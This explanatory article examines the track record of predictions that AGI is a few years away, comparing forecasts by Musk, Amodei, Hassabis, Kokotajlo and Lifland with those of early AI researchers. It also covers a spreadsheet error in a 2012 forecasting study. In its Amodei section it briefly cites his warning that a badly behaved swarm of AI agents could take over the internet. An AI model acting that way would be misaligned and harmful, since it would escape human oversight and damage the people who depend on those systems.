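# The prediction that AGI is two years away: its track record and why it is hard to falsify

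## What does the claim that AGI is two years away say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Several large companies now aim to build AGI, and their leaders often expect to succeed soon. By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario of how AI might develop.

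Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, made a bolder forecast on 8 April 2024, in a live interview on the social network X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes his guess that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year".

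### Event, date, probability and conditions

A timeline forecast states when AI will reach some milestone. It has four parts: an event, a date, the probability that the event happens by that date, and the conditions the forecast assumes. Musk's sentence is definite only about the date, and even that is somewhat flexible.

Musk did not say what the AI would be smarter at. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the systems of its day as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks. A generous judge could therefore say that the event Musk predicted had happened by the end of 2025, while a strict judge would wait for a machine that is better than the best physicist at physics and better than the best novelist at writing novels.

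The predicted date is "around" the end of 2025. Musk put it differently elsewhere in the same interview. BusinessLIVE's *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025* (2024), a Reuters story, quotes him as answering that if AGI means "smarter than the smartest human", it is "probably next year, within two years". Two years from the interview is early April 2026, so he gave two deadlines a little over three months apart.

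The claim's only indication of probability is the word "probably", which literally means more than 50%. Someone who puts the probability at 55% and someone who puts it at 95% can both use the word honestly. The difference matters once the date has passed, because the person at 55% thought there was a 45% chance of being wrong.

Musk's quoted sentence has no conditions. *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, adds the condition that the supply of electricity and hardware keeps up with demand, but this is the newspaper's paraphrase. Musk did say that chips had been a bottleneck the year before, that voltage transformers were one at the time, and that electricity would be one in a year or two. He gave no figure for how much electricity would be enough, so a shortage can explain almost any delay.

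Both of Musk's deadlines have passed. People who agree on everything AI could do at the end of 2025 may still disagree about whether he was right.

Forecasters can make better predictions than this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November 2026 forecast of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The main event it forecasts is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", and the table compares this forecast with Musk's.

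| Part | Musk, April 2024 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI "smarter than any one human" | AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Date | Around the end of 2025, or within two years | Some point in 2027 |
| Probability | "Probably" | "Likely" |
| Conditions | None in Musk's own sentence | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

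This forecast is also vague in places. "Likely," like "probably," doesn't specify a probability, and people could disagree about which slowdowns are substantial. The group does give a numerical range for a second event, a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks. Despite the vague wording, a reader in January 2028 will know what to look for.

### One date, several events

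Musk sets an unusually high bar for AGI. Much of the industry uses the term for AI that matches human capacity and "superintelligent" for AI that exceeds it in every area, though definitions vary from company to company, as Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* points out. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a scheme that puts AI "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" on a separate level above AI that equals an average person. Musk's AGI would belong to the higher level.

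Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a definition that turns on breadth. AGI is "a system that's capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and in early 2025 Hassabis thought it "probably a handful of years away". On this definition one missing ability is enough to disqualify a system, however brilliant it is otherwise. (Physical skills do not count, an omission to which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects.)

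The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues calculated show how much breadth can matter. They took a well-educated adult as the standard, split intelligence into ten domains, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The systems knew a great deal but had severe deficits elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another, because this standard requires a system to match the adult in all of them.

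Under a third kind of definition, AGI is AI that could replace people who work remotely. In November 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became lead author of *AI 2027*, gave even odds that by 2027 AI would be able to automate "99% of currently fully remote jobs", according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Such an AI would have to be as useful as an ordinary competent employee in nearly every job that people can do through a computer, but it need not be smarter than the smartest human.

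Forecasters who name the same date can be predicting different things. Suppose three forecasters, one for each definition, all predict AGI by the end of 2028, and by then an AI beats every living person on any problem that can be written down, but forgets each evening what it learned during the day. The forecaster who meant "smarter than the smartest human" will claim success. The one who meant all human cognitive abilities will have to concede, since lasting memory is one of them. The one who meant remote work will have to check how many of the jobs can be done without lasting memory.

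Even when forecasters agree on what AGI must be able to do, they may be predicting the day it first exists in a laboratory, the day it is in wide use, or the day its effects show up in the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate these stages in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the authors checked. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may well spread faster, since adopting software doesn't require a new factory floor.

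A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows roughly how much the forecast date can depend on the definition used. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116, 69 years later. Some of that gap is the time it takes to put machines to work, but the wording of the questions may also explain part of it. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

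### Median date and modal year

Forecasters who do give probabilities usually spread them over many years, and there are two common ways to boil the spread down to a single date. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The modal year is the single year that the forecaster thinks likeliest. The two can lie far apart, as in this invented forecast from the end of 2026:

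| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 10% | 35% |
| 2030 | 8% | 43% |
| 2031 | 6% | 49% |
| 2032 | 5% | 54% |
| Later, or never | 46%, with no single year above 5% | |

This forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2028, but their median date is early 2032. They can truthfully say that the most likely year for AGI is two years away while also thinking there is a 75% chance that it won't arrive by the end of 2028. The two dates differ because the early probability is concentrated in a few years and the rest is spread over decades. That distribution is natural for someone who thinks AI progress will either continue and reach AGI soon or hit an obstacle of unknown size.

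In real forecasts, too, the most likely year (the mode) can be earlier than the median, and this has caused confusion. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' modal year when they published it in April 2025. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario to explain this. According to the AI Futures Project, when Kokotajlo later gave a new median, The Washington Post compared it with the old modal year. That comparison makes the change in his forecast look larger than it was. Musk's "probably around the end of next year" is closer to a claim about the median, because anyone who thinks an event more likely than not by a certain date has a median no later than that date.

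### Falsifiable, resolved, calibrated

A forecast is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. No observation in a given year could show that "AGI is coming soon" is wrong. Sometimes an outsider can make a vague forecast testable. Anthropic has predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines that term precisely enough for the prediction to be "falsified or proven true", and gives it a chance of about 6%.

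Resolving a forecast means checking it against conditions written down beforehand and declaring that it came true or failed. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus need to do this to score the probabilities that members of the public enter. Sarma and colleagues note that such sites cannot cleanly resolve a question about "reaching AGI" and have to choose something narrower and more concrete. A narrower target is easier to reach, so the dates on these sites are probably earlier than dates for AGI in a fuller sense.

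A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, if a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so a probability is hard to test even when the event is clearly defined. If 2027 ends without AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, Lifland and colleagues can reply that they gave it only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

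AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody has a record of dating it correctly. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can still build a record on smaller and earlier events. The *AI 2027* team included what they call "concrete, falsifiable predictions" about 2025 in their scenario, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later scored them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

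### Two questions

Axios makes a common complaint about all these forecasts, that "a few years" is close enough to tantalise people but far enough off that most will have forgotten the prediction when it falls due, so the forecaster can make it again. This complaint contains two charges, which need separate answers.

Some evidence points against the claim that the predicted date of AGI keeps receding. In April 2024, Musk predicted an earlier date than in his previous forecast, which had put "full" AGI in 2029. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years.

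Whether a forecast can be tested depends on how precisely it describes the event, not on whether its date keeps moving. A forecaster who names a new date every year but describes an exact event each time can be plainly wrong every year, while one who keeps the same date for a decade can describe the event so loosely that nobody could ever mark the forecast wrong.

People act on these dates. In RAND's 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought was left. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI will probably outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, and they call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowing of development. Investors have money at stake. When Tangen interviewed him, Musk was trying to raise billions of dollars for xAI at a valuation of $18 billion. Anyone choosing a long training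 or a career also has to guess what work will be left at the end of it. Kokotajlo applied his forecast to his own savings. In February 2024 he expected "to need the money sometime in the next 3 years", because that was about when he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50%.

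## Did earlier AI researchers also say that AGI was near?

Several founders of AI research predicted machines with human-level intelligence, but they usually expected them in about twenty years, and many of their colleagues thought it would take much longer. The person credited with the one famous early forecast of "a few years" denied saying it.

### What the founders said

The best-known early forecast is by Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped write some of the first AI programs. He predicted that "within twenty years" machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often cite the line from his 1965 book *The shape of automation for men and management*, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Muehlhauser wrote the review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker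 that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to distrust newer forecasts.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage lists work that people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Simon's reason was comparative advantage, which means that people keep the jobs in which machines outperform them by the least. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds the same principle in a 1960 paper by Simon on whether machines would manage corporations, and thinks that paper's predictions have held up remarkably well. But comparative advantage applies even when machines can do every job, so it makes Simon's forecast about employment less extreme without weakening his claim about what machines would be able to do.

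Simon had been vaguer in a talk in 1957. He said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He did give a date for chess, predicting that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Nobody disputes that Marvin Minsky, who later co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made two such predictions. In 1961 he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In his 1967 book *Computation*, he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is about 25 or 30 years, so the deadline for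 this forecast was in the 1990s.

The disputed quotation comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in the November 1970 Life magazine that quotes Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print, and decades later he still called it "made up". Muehlhauser mostly sides with him. Brad Darrach's article gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and misspells the name of Shakey, the robot it is about. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists behind Shakey, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. Even in this article, other researchers commonly answered "give us 15 years".

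The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. If the two events are roughly the same, he postponed his date by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970.

### What their colleagues expected

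Simon, Minsky and Good were prominent but may not have been typical. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and looked up many of the original predictions. He puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and concludes that some of the earliest researchers, but not all, thought AGI might be achieved within a couple of decades. Most early publications in the field contain no opinion on how fast it would advance, and optimists may have been more likely to write their views down.

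Some people who knew the work well were not persuaded. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, called such offers "nice bets" but asked how long everyone would have to wait, and whether he would live to see them settled.

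The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results, though according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% of respondents expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Nearly three quarters therefore expected it to take longer than Simon had predicted.

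The median answer in Michie's poll was fifty years. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, points out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost all later surveys had shorter medians, of thirty to forty years. She concludes that researchers "didn't just predict 'twenty years' every year since Dartmouth". The poll was crude. It seems to have offered only five answers, so people who thought thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty, and it apparently did not ask how confident they were. It is still a far larger sample than the famous quotations. Grace counts sixty-three respondents, compared with eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the database that most later studies use.

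The estimate of fifty years was also too short. That period ended in 2022, and even GPT-4, released a year later, scored far below a well-educated adult on the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues used.

From about 1973 to the early 1990s, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser knows of only three published forecasts of it by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on when computers would match the brain's estimated computing power. The second AI boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. At a 1984 panel, AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn that inflated expectations would end in disappointment.

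### The 95 predictions

The idea that AGI is always about twenty years away comes in large part from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) by searching the literature. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

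Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% probability attached, he took that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- For a prediction of partial or superintelligent AI with no other date, he used the date as it stood, because the list had about as many of one as of the other.

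Some cases needed a judgement call. For instance, "within thirty years" can mean a range or a deadline. The third rule also awkwardly gives Michie's whole poll no more weight than one author's guess.

Armstrong and Sotala then calculated how far ahead each predicted date was. The most common range was 16 to 25 years, which included 34 of the 95 predictions. The others varied so widely that experts often differed by fifty years. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and these had also clustered around that range.

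One cynical explanation is that researchers choose twenty years because it is close enough to make their work sound important and far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong before they retire. The clustering fits this explanation, but it would also fit honest guesses by people who saw no fundamental obstacle and had no way to measure how much work was left. Armstrong and Sotala stress that AGI forecasters get no feedback on their guesses, and research on expert judgement finds that experts do badly without it.

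They also tested a rival theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AGI for the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 of the predictions. The theory failed, as only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

### The spreadsheet error

The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, which suggested that knowing about AI did not help people predict it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated this finding. In May 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reported that the finding was based on a misread spreadsheet.

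Grace had noticed that the public version of the database had no column recording who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how a forecaster had arrived at a date, and one of these was headed "expert authority". A tick in it seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. It was ticked for 62 predictions and blank for 33, the same as the paper's counts of "experts" and "non-experts". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the paper had mistakenly treated this column as a record of who was an expert.

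As a result, experts who gave reasons for their dates had been classified as non-experts. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the Life journalist, counted as an expert. Five people, including Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups, because the database held several of their predictions.

Grace did not have time to classify all the forecasters properly, but AI Impacts had already sorted them into four groups by occupation, and Armstrong recalculated the distances for each:

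| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working specifically on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, perhaps because people who think a goal is close are more likely to work on it. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages are unreliable.

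This study therefore doesn't support the claim that expertise makes no difference. The clustering result still holds, because the total of 34 out of 95 doesn't depend on how the forecasters are labelled, and Armstrong still found a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". The result of the lifetime test also holds, because the test didn't use the faulty column.

The clustering around "twenty years" may also reflect the views of a few groups rather than AI research as a whole. When Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts by individuals from a version of the same collection, about 70% came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The institute that commissioned the search had close ties to the futurists, and most of the interviews appeared on a website it had created.

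### Two dates that stayed put

At least two well-known forecasters named a year for AGI long ago and have stuck to it, so not every forecaster moves the date a year later every year.

Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Armstrong and Sotala quote him as calling this one of his "key (and consistent) predictions." In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if people who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a human. The test is narrower than most definitions of AGI, since a machine could converse perfectly and still lack other human abilities. It also makes the prediction unusually easy to check.

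Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028 and was 90% confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011, Legg left the forecast unchanged, giving 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. He assumed that nothing like a nuclear war would intervene. The median of the type of distribution he chose lies between those two years, so he was giving slightly better than even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

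Legg repeated the date in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, which the website Frontier Voices dates to December 2025. By then he was describing his prediction more exactly. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI", which could also invent scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later. Frontier Voices credits Legg with predicting minimal AGI since 2009, but Al Fin's report uses only the phrase "human level". His date has not moved if he meant ordinary human ability all along, but it is now in the early 2030s if he meant the whole range of human achievement.

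The gap between the day of a forecast and the date it names has shrunk since the early decades. It was fifty years for the median respondent in Michie's poll and about twenty in the typical published prediction. Legg's date was 16 to 19 years away in 2009, and Kurzweil's was 17 years away in 2012. Neither has changed his forecast, and both dates are now at most about three years away. Other forecasters have also only recently begun to name dates this close. Demis Hassabis, who spoke of "a handful of years" in early 2025, now expects AGI within two to three, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

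## Whose dates have moved since 2020, and in which direction?

Some prominent forecasters have moved their AGI dates later since 2020, others have moved them earlier, and two have done both within two years. Elon Musk's forecasts come closest to fitting the complaint that AGI is always a few years away, but even in his case, the direction of the change depends on which forecast you start from.

### How to measure a moving date

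The remaining time is the gap between the day someone makes a forecast and the date the forecast names. The drift rate is the number of years by which a forecaster's date moves later for each year that passes:

drift rate = (new date − old date) ÷ (time between the two forecasts)

Suppose someone says in January 2024 that AGI will arrive in January 2028, and two years later says January 2029. The date has moved one year later in two years, so the drift rate is 0.5, and the remaining time has fallen from four years to three. Someone who keeps the same date has a drift rate of 0. At a drift rate of 1, the forecast always puts AGI the same number of years away, which is roughly what Axios accuses forecasters of. Above 1, the remaining time grows. Below 0, the date moves earlier, so the remaining time falls by more than a year each year.

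Few spoken forecasts name an exact day, so calculating a drift rate takes some rounding. "Two to three years" can be treated as two and a half years, and a year given without a month as the middle of that year, which is also how the AI Futures Project treats its members' old forecasts. Rounding can easily introduce an error of half a year. That hardly matters for forecasts made five years apart, but it can exceed the real change between forecasts made four months apart.

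Comparing a forecaster's dates is more misleading when the predicted event has changed. If a forecaster first predicts a chatbot that can pass for a person and later predicts a machine that outperforms Nobel laureates, the second date should be later, and the gap doesn't show that the forecaster has postponed anything.

### Elon Musk

In 2017, Musk responded to a study that forecast AI would outperform humans at everything by 2060. He thought it would happen around 2030 to 2040 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, and in 2023 he predicted "full" AGI for 2029.

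In April 2024, Musk forecast AGI for the end of 2025. A month later Logan Kilpatrick, a product head at Google, asked him how long it would be until AGI, and Musk replied, "Next year". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) cited that answer in December 2025, when Musk was saying that xAI could reach AGI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026.

In 2026 Musk gave at least three more dates. In the most definite prediction, posted on 31 August, he said AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, excluding only work that involves "shaping atoms". *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post.

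| Forecast made | Event | Predicted date | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI outperforms humans at everything | 2030–2040 | 13–23 years |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | By mid-2025 | Under 5 years |
| 2023 | "Full" AGI | 2029 | About 6 years |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | 1.7 years |
| December 2025 | AGI | Perhaps 2026 | 2 years or less |
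| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | As early as the end of 2026 | 0.9 years |
| August 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | 1.3 years |
| September 2026 | AI will "beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 1.3–2.3 years |

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI forecasts, says Musk has "quietly" moved his date from 2025 to 2027. Mehta, writing three weeks later, describes a timeline that "keeps shrinking". They can disagree because the direction depends on the starting point. The August 2026 date is about seven years earlier than the 2017 date, two and a half years later than the 2020 date, earlier than the 2023 date, and two years later than the April 2024 date.

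The period since April 2024 gives the fairest comparison, because Musk has spoken often and described roughly the same event. His date moved two years later in 2.4 years, or about 0.8 years per year, so the remaining time slowly shrank even as the date moved later. At Davos in January 2026, for example, he gave a date a year later than his 2024 one, but it was less than a year away, compared with 1.7 years in 2024.

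The predicted event has changed somewhat. A machine could be smarter than any one person without being superhuman at every digital task, since it might still be clumsy at video editing, for example. If the August 2026 prediction sets a higher bar, some of the two-year shift comes from predicting a different event. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) attributes a weaker claim to Musk than the one in his post, saying he predicts that AI will "match or exceed" people in "nearly all" digital work.

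Musk's separate forecast for when AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined is the plainest example of a prediction that stays equally far away. In April 2024 he expected it in five years, which means spring 2029. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that it was about five years away, which means summer 2031, according to *ماسك* (2026), a report in the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم. The date moved later by as much time as had passed, so the drift rate is 1. Five is a round number, though, and if Musk would have accepted "four" or "six" in 2026, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4.

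The two forecasts are easy to mix up. The headline of Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, leaves out the word "combined". A reader who added that headline to the table would conclude that Musk had postponed his date by more than four years between January and July, and then in August had moved it more than three years earlier.

### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made two different predictions that critics have sometimes treated as one. In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei answered that it depended on the threshold. He said a model that seems "like a generally well-educated human" in an hour's conversation could arrive "in two or three years", and that the main thing that could prevent it would be a slowdown for safety reasons, whether by one company, the industry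 or the government.

His later forecasts are about "powerful AI", which he defines in a 2024 essay and again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). Such an AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and it can work without supervision on tasks that last days or weeks. Millions of copies can run at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

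| Forecast made | Event | Amodei's forecast | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Seems well-educated in an hour's conversation | Could happen in 2–3 years | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026, maybe 2027, as he later recalled it | 2026 to 2027 |
| January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2–3 years | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
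| February 2025 | A country of geniuses | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | 2026 to 2030 |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI | Perhaps only 1–2 years, perhaps considerably longer | Early 2027 or later |
| February 2026 | A country of geniuses | Even odds of 1–2 years, maybe 1–3; 90% within ten years | Early 2027 to early 2029 |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI | Likely if scaling laws hold "only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

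In March 2025, *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him* (Marcus) quoted the 2023 exchange as a prediction that AGI would come in two to three years. Marcus writes that AGI was plainly not about to arrive in 2025, so Amodei had "quietly slipped his predictions back" and now mostly spoke of 2026 and 2027. He compares this to Musk's habits and suspects that Amodei wants to raise Anthropic's valuation.

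The obvious reply is that the two statements are about different thresholds. Holding an hour's conversation like an educated person is much easier than doing original science for weeks without help. A supporter of Marcus could object that a "generally well-educated human" and a member of a country of geniuses don't sound very different, and that Patel had asked about human-level AI.

The reply is stronger because by February 2026 one threshold had been passed and the other had not. Patel interviewed Amodei again that month, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Patel), and told him that his 2023 prediction had been right. Amodei said that the country of geniuses clearly did not exist yet, and that if it did, "everyone in this room would know it". Patel was still dissatisfied, because he had assumed in 2023 that a machine able to talk like an educated person could also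 do much of an office worker's job, and it could not. His disappointment explains why Marcus heard a forecast of AGI, although Amodei had described something less.

Marcus's charge fits what happened next somewhat better. In a February 2025 statement for the AI summit in Paris, Anthropic said the country of geniuses could arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027". A year later Amodei told Patel he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. The midpoint of the forecast range therefore moved 0.6 to 1.1 years later in one year. The comparison is shaky because "possibly" may have meant a chance well under 50%, in which case a later date at even odds would not be a postponement. In the same interview, Amodei also repeated "2026, maybe 2027" as his hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

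Since then he has tied the date to a condition. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) says powerful AI is likely if scaling laws continue, meaning that AI systems keep improving predictably as companies train them with more computing power. By September he thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, largely because AI now helps to build its successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and calls on companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from November, says that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain" and proposes legal speed limits. In 2023 he had named a deliberate slowdown as the exception to his forecast. He now wants one, so if powerful AI arrives late, it may be hard to tell whether his forecast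 was wrong or the slowdown he campaigned for caused the delay.

### Demis Hassabis

Demis Hassabis has moved his date closer. He long said that AGI was at least five to ten years away, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. He shortened this to three to five years at the start of 2026, and to two to three years in October.

*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, reports Demis Hassabis's forecasts from April to October. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take a year. In October he told The Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

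If he did say three to five years in January, his date has moved from about the start of 2030 to the spring of 2029. It moved three quarters of a year earlier in about the same length of time, a drift rate of roughly −1. Kanchwala cautions that other outlets report him giving longer windows early in 2026, at Davos and at a summit in India, so his exact path is in dispute. A longer window in January or February would make the later shift larger, so it is fairly safe to say that his date moved earlier, but not by how much.

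Hassabis hasn't lowered his standard for AGI, which still requires all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In February 2026 he proposed a test in which an AI would have to rediscover some of Einstein's physics using only what people knew beforehand. Reports differ on the details. Kanchwala describes a system trained on knowledge up to 1911 that must find general relativity, while 程 gives a cutoff of 1901 and says the system must reach the results of Einstein's 1905 papers. Either version is far beyond what an ordinary person can do.

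### Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have the most complete records, because their AI Futures Project has published their past median forecasts and the statements behind them. Each forecaster's last three medians, from January 2026 onwards, are for the arrival of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project calls this a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, and uses it as its definition of AGI when comparing the older forecasts too.

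| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| First half of 2022 (July for Lifland) | 2029 | About 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
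| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Around the end of 2027 |

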